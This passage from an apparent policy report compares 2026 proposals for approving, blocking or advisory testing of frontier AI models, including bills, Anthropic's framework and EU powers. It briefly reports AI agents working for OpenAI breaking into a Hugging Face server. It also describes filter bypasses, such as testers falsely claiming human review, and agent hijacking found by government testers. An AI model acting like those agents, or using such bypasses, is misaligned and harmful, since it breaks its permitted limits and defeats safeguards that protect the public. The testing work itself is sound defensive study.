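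AI Now Institute researchers also see weaknesses in the comparison with the FDA. They warn that approval could turn into "check-box certification", distract from the powers that existing agencies already have, and create openings for regulatory capture. Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West, who wrote the report, say the group behind it did not try to agree on findings. Supporters of licensing often cite the institute, but it has explained what an "FDA for AI" could achieve without recommending that Congress create one.

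The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, went further in *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. The study covers foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which companies can adapt to many tasks. It proposes applying to them the principles that the FDA uses for high-risk medical devices, according to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report*. Stein and Dunlop admire the FDA's oversight because it starts before a company has settled on a design and continues after the product is on sale. The agency can inspect a company's data and systems at will, and companies have to report failures to a central registry.

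In the Tech Policy Press interview *An FDA for AI?*, the interviewee described the approval gate as the point at which a regulator can get valuable information before the risk spreads. The FDA built its expertise over the years by dealing with companies at that point. The interviewee also stressed that a drug company has to prove its case, whereas in AI the burden often falls on the regulator, and gave Britain as an example despite its AI Safety Institute.

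The FDA already has some experience with AI. By May 2024 it had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, as Salvador notes, though each has a stated medical purpose.

*Certified Safe* draws on the Ada Lovelace study. Salvador calls that study the most intensive earlier treatment of the subject, but points out that Stein and Dunlop neither assess how well approval would work for AI nor set out a detailed scheme.

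### The proposals of 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI's dangers, made the best-known call for approval in 2026. On a podcast released on 6 October, he said that convincing the FDA to approve a drug takes "about $1 billion worth of work" and that something similar "seems like the very least we should have for AI" (*He Helped Create Modern AI*, Entrepreneur).

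According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Hinton had recently attended a closed-door briefing for senators where the idea of treating AI like medicine came up, and he endorsed it. Afterwards he was slightly more hopeful about politicians, though he noted that the senators who attended were those already worried about AI. He does not want to stop AI development because he considers its benefits to science and medicine too large, but he thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare.

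His billion-dollar figure is for drugs, and he may not have meant it as a price for AI. Taken literally, it would have been several times the cost of training the leading models of 2024, which was somewhat over $100 million. The biggest developers could perhaps afford that, but their smaller rivals could not.

Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* reported that part of Hinton's concern comes from the July attack in which AI agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack if OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. The attack is better evidence for Salvador's controls on how a company trains and tests a model than for approval before release.

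In an interview published on 3 November, Hinton proposed an international authority modelled on drug control. Before marketing a model, companies would have to give the authority evidence for comparing the model's expected benefits with the damage it could do (Libnanews' *AI*). The proposal is close to what Marcus described to the Senate in 2023, and much more ambitious than a single American agency. Hinton has not said which models would need approval or how long the authority would have to decide.

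Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington State, published a plan on 1 October that concerns companies more than models. Her National AI Charter Act, based on bank regulation, would require every AI company to have a public charter. Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on charters for smaller ones (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Charters would have to be reapproved every ten years.

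High-risk systems would need a further approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their companies were complying. Much of the plan has little to do with catastrophe. Jayapal would put union and public-interest representatives on company boards, keep AI companies out of search and social media, and bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan.

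Jayapal's proposal is an outline that she has not introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast notes that it does not define "AI company". A company's value is also a poor measure of danger, because a firm worth $5 billion might sell harmless translation software while one worth $500 million trains a hazardous model. An office in the Treasury grants national bank charters, but under this proposal Congress would decide on individual companies. That would invite lobbying, and a company whose charter was running out would depend on Congress to act in time.

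The proposal closest to becoming law, the American AI Security Act, is narrower. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, according to MeriTalk. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

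The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for "covered foundation models". Before releasing such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

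Gottheimer announced the bill in September, saying that "warning signs" were "flashing red" (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). In November he argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Salvador had also doubted that private regulators could do the job, partly because the models are too valuable to hand to small firms.

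| Proposal | What triggers a review | Who decides | Deadline | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador's plan | A plan to train with more than 10^26 operations | A new federal agency | A timetable agreed for each project | The developer can neither train nor release the model |
| Hinton's call | The release of an AI product, with no threshold | A regulator like the FDA, or an international authority | None stated | The product stays unreleased |
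| Jayapal's charter plan | Operating as an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Congress or a new authority for companies; federal approval for systems | None reported for decisions; charters last ten years | The company has no right to operate, and the system stays unreleased |
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial change | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, plus 30 more if extended | The developer may release the model |

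Gottheimer and Lawler's bill therefore does not strictly require approval before release. A covered model has to wait up to 60 days, after which it can be released if the government has not acted. American drug law worked much like this between 1938 and 1962, when the FDA had 60 days to object to a new medicine. Under that system, thalidomide stayed off the market because a medical officer, Frances Kelsey, rejected the application. Such a deadline can work if the reviewers are alert and can insist on proper answers.

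The review's effectiveness would depend heavily on when the NSA's 30 days begin. The FDA can refuse an incomplete application, so a drug company gains nothing by sending in half the data. If the review period for an AI model started as soon as the developer granted access, a company could supply thin documentation, answer questions slowly and release its model on day 61.

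## Mandatory testing with a power to block a dangerous model

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would make developers wait a month or two for the government before releasing any covered model. Several other 2026 proposals would instead require developers to test their models but let them release a tested model without asking permission. The government could block a model only for reasons the law lists in advance.

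The strength of such a law depends on its details. It may let the government step in because a developer skipped a required test, or because the model itself is dangerous. An official may be able to give the order alone, or may need a judge's approval. Some drafts also cover a model's use inside the company.

### Why block rather than license

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up this position in June 2026. He explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had held back until then because he thought a strict law would miss its target. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He also worried that officials often lack the information to judge economic trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects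 until it is too late to manage them easily, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that the evidence they produced would show lawmakers what to regulate.

Amodei changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he thought proved frontier models could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to those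 four risks and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Amodei took the FAA as his model, but a new aircraft needs a certificate before it can fly, and his outline has no equivalent requirement for AI models. American car regulation is a closer match. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their new cars meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

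Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps soon, and that governments may then need stricter rules. Until then, he wants laws for the dangers that are already emerging.

His position also avoids a difficulty in Salvador's plan for approving models. An agency that certifies models needs a full list of requirements, and Salvador thought writing that list was one of the deepest problems he faced. An agency with the power to block models can start without one, because it only has to recognise a serious danger when a test reveals it. Either agency might miss an unfamiliar danger, but reviewers with a veto could at least hold a model back while they investigated an odd result.

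Other supporters worry that officials would misuse a licensing power. An agency could hold back a company it dislikes by leaving its application unread, whereas to halt a model it would have to give a reason that a court can examine. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for a clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases, and for penalties that do not depend on political whims. The group had in mind June, when by its account the Trump administration's pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI amounted to de facto licensing. But ARI would also require models to pass an evaluation before public release, which is close to requiring approval.

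In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts security review before release as reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds and time limits. She points to export controls on encryption as an example of how a law could limit discretion without revealing secrets. For decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules, so companies knew which products were covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified.

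The main weakness of this position is that some releases cannot be reversed. OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on servers they control or rent, so they can cut off access quickly, but nobody can recall a model whose parameters are public. A power to block an open model is therefore useful only if officials learn of the danger before the release, which goes ahead by default unless they block it.

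### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which turns Amodei's outline into detailed provisions. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it is mainly the financial tests that exempt small firms. An agency would review the criteria every year, and lawmakers might later add a test based on what a model can do.

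A covered developer would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model and a wider risk report every six months. It would report any critical safety incident to the government within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, work with the developer's most capable models and publish an assessment of the developer's claims. Anthropic concedes that few such evaluators exist and expects developers to shop around for lenient ones. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best of them at random when the stakes are high.

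Anthropic was least definite about the power to block, for which it offered lawmakers a range of options. An agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards working.

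The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

The first three grounds would be fairly easy to prove. An agency could use them against a developer that gave its evaluator only two days and a slow connection, without having to show that the model was dangerous. The fourth depends on the judgement of the developer or the evaluator. Under an optional safeguard that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", officials could not act on their own view of a model's danger, even if a government biologist noticed something that both the company and its evaluator had missed. Another option would make the agency go to court for every remedy, though lawmakers could allow temporary emergency orders that would lapse unless a judge upheld them.

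By October Anthropic had drafted a bill and was showing it privately to members of Congress. Politico obtained a copy. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an "imminent enumerated risk", even if they had noticed the problem earlier. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

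That last condition rules out only the crudest influence. Rif Saurous of the non-profit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they are invited back (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic suggested in June, would ease that pressure, but press accounts of the bill do not mention it.

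Commerce could not halt a model itself, even if it agreed with the evaluator. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the department would have to ask a federal judge, who could order a suspension only if the danger was imminent and met the bill's threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

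The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Under the bill, the government would need a judge's approval to force such a halt again.

The draft bill is narrower than the June framework and no longer includes automated AI research among the grounds for a halt. The framework took its definition of catastrophic risk from California's law, which uses "foreseeable and material" risks to decide what developers must assess and disclose. The bill would use similar figures for the much more serious decision of whether to halt a model, and it replaces "material" with "imminent". It would also override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, although in June Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless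 Congress enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. In June, Axios had predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect its own lead.

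### One model under two laws

A hypothetical case shows how this approach differs from an approval rule. Suppose a large company, Larch, finishes training a model on 1 March. Without its filters, the model would give a trained biologist real help in making a dangerous virus. Larch's tests suggest that the filters stop nearly all such requests, and the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

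Under Anthropic's bill, Larch publishes its report and releases the model on 15 March. Larch's evaluator starts the next periodic assessment in April and finishes on 15 May. It finds a way to reword requests that gets past the filters one time in five, and must decide whether this is an imminent risk. If so, it tells the Commerce Department by 18 May, and officials check the finding and go to court on 1 June.

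In court, Larch's lawyers argue that nobody is known to have used the trick, that growing a virus takes months and a laboratory, and that Larch fixed the fault on 20 May. The government could easily lose. If it wins and the judge halts the model on 10 June, the public will have had access to it for 87 days. If instead the evaluator thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, it does not have to make the 72-hour report, and the department would struggle to build a case. Larch may still repair the filters to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

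Under an approval rule, Larch sends its evidence to the agency on 1 March. Reviewers find the same fault on 15 May, while the model is still inside the company. Larch has to show that its filters hold, so the reviewers can block the release without proving that deaths are imminent. Larch spends six weeks on the repair, the agency tests the model again, and the release comes on 1 August. Larch has waited five months, the last two because of the fault, and nobody outside the company has been exposed to the faulty model.

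If the filters had worked from the start, customers would have received the model on 15 March under Anthropic's bill and kept using it without interruption. Under the approval rule, reviewers would have looked for faults until 15 May, found none and approved the model on 1 June. Customers would have waited 78 more days for a harmless product, which matters if, for example, hospitals would have used it to find weaknesses in their software. The agency cannot tell a faulty model from a safe one until it has reviewed them, so it has to delay both.

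The case also shows how much the bill leaves to the judge. Suppose experts think there is a one in 100 chance that someone will use Larch's model to cause 10,000 deaths in the next few months. That averages out to 100 deaths, twice the bill's threshold, but the most likely number is zero. Press accounts of the draft mention no minimum probability, so one judge might call this a risk of killing more than 50 people and another might call it speculation. The word "imminent" is similarly open to interpretation, since it fits a model that is attacking a power grid better than one that could teach someone to grow a virus by next spring.

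Both versions of the case begin when training ends. By 30 November Amodei wanted the government to step in earlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his new outline for legislation keeps independent testing and the power to block but adds mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. It also adds a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Because the wait would apply whether or not anyone had found a fault, it is closer to an approval requirement than anything in the October bill. Casar, whose own bill would require approval, was not persuaded and wrote that laws are better than blog posts.

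### What other American texts would allow

OpenAI published its plan eight days before Amodei's essay. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, but only once it had enough expertise and staff. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The tests would be compulsory, but the plan belongs with advisory testing because failing them would not block a release.

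In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology compares the plan's proposed evaluation to a well-funded team of government testers with a disclosure rule attached. The evaluation would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. She would replace the automatic permission with a time-limited extension, or give CAISI enough money to keep up. She sees some merit in not placing a single government censor between a company and its release, but she thinks the plan leaves only disclosure and lawsuits to deal with catastrophic risks, and these come too late to undo a disaster.

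Another of Khan's criticisms, that the company relies on private evaluators, also applies to Anthropic. Private evaluation hardly exists as a profession yet. Because there are only about five frontier developers to examine, Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently.

Congress's main text on the subject began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LawAI attributes Trahan's support partly to news of Mythos's capabilities. The 269-page draft included reporting duties, mandatory outside audits and possible civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). It would have barred states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years (Grande,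 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). State attorneys general could still have sought penalties, but the federal government could have frozen any such lawsuit by filing its own (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes it as the core of the earlier draft with firmer enforcement and without the sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says the bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and would require the very largest developers to retain auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict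 a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The danger must therefore be about as imminent as in Anthropic's draft, but the Secretary could act without first going to a judge. That may be why Bullock ranks the FRONTIER Act higher. The difference in evidence matters more than the difference in speed, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day in urgent cases. A Secretary can act on classified or incomplete information, whereas a judge would ask for proof. This makes it easier for the Secretary to stop a real danger, but also to punish a company.

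The FRONTIER Act may change again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu of California plans to promote, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown only after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, which makes this power closer to disaster response than to control over release. The requirement that companies be able to shut their systems down would still be useful under any of these laws.

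The Senate's draft is the hardest to judge because it is unpublished. Stan attributes its terms to a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. In a post quoted by Semafor, Cruz described the subject as biological or nuclear threats. If he meant that literally, the bill would not cover cyberattacks.

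The three senators later came close to introducing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to the news outlet Punchbowl's sources. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays that Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. If the report is right, Anthropic, which in June had called for a power to block dangerous models, was by then resisting one version of it.

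The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The Energy Department already sorts nuclear facilities in a similar way, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences. An official could then check whether a model had the safeguards required for its level, which is easier than judging whether a disaster is imminent, though assigning the level would be hard.

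California may act before Congress does. On 16 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations that would let state officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and the record of state bills is not encouraging. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that up to June 2026 the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice had passed.

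| Text | When the government could act | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI finds a risk | Recommend safeguards |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer breaks its main duties | Seek civil penalties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | Ask a federal judge to suspend the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Order a suspension or restriction |
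| AI Kill Switch Act | A system has caused certain catastrophic incidents | Order a shutdown |
| Senate draft | The government judges the model unsafe | Block the release, subject to challenge in court |
| California recommendations | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | Order a halt at once, with court review afterwards |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, would go further than any of these. Its model bill of 4 December, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

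### The European Commission's power

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need the Commission's approval to put the model on the market. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

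The Commission can demand documents and examine a model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may open talks with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

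The European test is much looser than the American ones. The Commission may make these requests where they are "necessary and appropriate", and the test doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or require the danger to be imminent. It can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Under that wording, the Commission could have told Larch to repair its filters in May without predicting when anyone would use the virus.

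## Testing that informs but cannot block

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain have tested frontier models before release, but neither can issue orders to developers. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a developer to withdraw a model.

### What the testers get and whom they tell

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, in cooperation with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*,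 described the memoranda as not legally binding.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The emphasis moved from safety towards national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists "voluntary product improvements" and a clear picture of international competition in AI among the aims. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

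Britain relied on promises too. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic undertook before the Bletchley summit of November 2023 to give AISI early access to their most advanced models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*

Testers need more than the product that customers see. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing. It also asks that testers be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk regularly with the engineers who know it best. Testers can use the helpful-only version to find out what the model can do, and the finished version to find out how much of that a user could reach.

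AISI sorts its tests into three tiers:

- **Light.** Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- **Standard.** If those tests turn up something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks devising attacks and examining particular answers by hand.
- **Elevated.** For a large jump in ability, outside experts probe the model at length, and the institute may compare people working with and without its help. This can take several weeks.

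This scheme, which AISI called its ideal, depends on the developer handing over the model early enough. To save time, the institute writes its methods and a draft of the report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, though nobody yet knows how similar the two would have to be.

Developers receive test results before the public does. When the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release, according to NIST. In the United States, specialists from other agencies can join the tests and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The public receives only some of the information. AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model to pass its tests, and it also withholds commercial and security secrets.

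Neither the 2024 memoranda nor the 2026 agreements, as NIST describes them, oblige a developer to do anything with the findings.

### Why stop at advice

A developer that could lose a product because of a test has reason to show the testers only what the law requires. If a bad result means only that it must fix the problem, it can expose its weak points with less risk. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how much it shared when UK AISI attacked its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that watch for misuse, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met roughly weekly between May and August 2025. A law could compel OpenAI to hand over the documents, but it could hardly make engineers enthusiastic about helping someone break their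 own work. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and it does not list what the company withheld.

Advisory testing also lets officials learn before a legislature fixes the rules. AISI thought the science was too new for a tester to certify a model as safe, and its later measurements support that caution. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. A statute based on the November figure would have been out of date within half a year.

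Tests can have flaws that show up only in use. CAISI and Scale AI built a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models often flagged a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway. Many of them would have met a rule that only required models to recognise dangerous questions.

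Early test findings also help defenders. AISI's findings feed into the advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives to businesses, which can then install updates or tighten access to their networks. The time they gain depends on how soon the developer releases the model. If it goes on sale to the public a week after the test, attackers get it before most companies have read the advice.

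Finally, no official has to declare a model safe. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, stated that it was not a regulator, that it gave no warranty for its feedback and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. It aimed to act as an "early warning system". An adviser therefore does not need the complete list of requirements that Salvador's approval agency would have to write.

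### What the tests have changed

The best-known example is the AI Security Institute's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025.

They also placed Mythos Preview in a simulated company network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. They estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never finished.

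AISI's test networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It advised organisations to keep software updated, control access and log activity. Its report made no recommendation on whether to release the model.

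Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from general sale, so the published test did not cause that decision, though a public report would not show any private advice given before 7 April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could be luck. The first success on the industrial simulation is better evidence of progress. It came only a month after the first results, so a government has to keep repeating a test, however it uses the results.

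Other tests have led developers to change their products. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on its biological safeguards, and OpenAI repaired software, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters.

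Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its filters before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found they could get past the filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed a request. Another of their attacks worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

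None of these published accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of what government testers found. Perhaps no finding was bad enough, or perhaps the companies preferred not to mention the delay or cancellation. The clearest case of a government restricting a frontier model, the export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, relied on a legal power that neither institute has.

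### The compulsory version: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

Two years after their licensing framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would make testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over the model's code, training data and parameters on request. The duty would begin at the start of a training run. No one could deploy such a model without complying, and a violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

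A bad result by itself would not bar release. The ban on deployment applies only to a developer that fails to take part or withholds information. The programme would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. But the bill sets no pass mark and does not oblige anyone to follow the recommendations, so a developer could release a model the same day it received a report of severe risks.

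The bill does not specify how long testing may take, or whether it must finish before release. A developer that had supplied everything the department asked for could argue that it was free to release its model. The department might answer that a company that releases its model partway through testing is not participating. The bill does not define participation, so a court would probably have to decide.

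The programme's definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which covers ordinary software faults. The programme would also collect data on the likelihood that a model will seriously damage competition or the labour market, which no laboratory test can measure. Such definitions could keep almost any model off the market if the law required approval, but under this programme they would mostly make the report longer.

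The senators had not given up on licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then update it every year. The plan would have to recommend "licensing requirements" and certification procedures based on the test data. The programme would also prepare options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Unlike the 2023 framework, the bill would have Congress fund the gathering of evidence before deciding whether to license.

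Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a personal blog, was unconvinced. It called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that was "certain to morph" into active regulation, and noted that it provided no new money. A duty backed by a million-dollar daily fine is regulation, but Congress would still have to pass a second law before anyone needed a licence. The idea has outlasted the original bill. A longer bill on the website of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes sections with the same headings.

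### Advice and approval compared

| | Voluntary testing | 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a developer cooperates | Free expert help, reputation, fear of stricter rules | A fine of at least $1 million a day | It cannot release the model otherwise |
| A bad result | The developer decides what to do | A formal report, after which release is still legal | The agency refuses approval |
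| A slow tester | The model may go out with less testing | The model can probably go out | The model waits |
| Who bears the blame for harm | The developer | The developer | The developer and the agency that approved it |
| What the public learns | What the tester and developer publish | No publication required; Congress gets a yearly plan | At least whether the agency approved the model |

For Larch, the invented company whose filters failed one time in five, advice from a government tester would be enough, and it would achieve the same result as an approval agency in less time. Suppose the tester receives Larch's model on 1 March, two weeks before the planned release, and finds the fault on 12 March. If the repair takes five days, Larch will very likely postpone the release by two days, so nobody outside the company will use the faulty version.

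If the repair takes six weeks and a rival is about to release a similar model, Larch's managers might reasonably trust their own estimate of the risk over the tester's, and waiting would lose them a great deal. An approval requirement would make them wait anyway. The two systems therefore differ most when a finding is both serious and expensive to fix. The published record of voluntary testing contains no such case.

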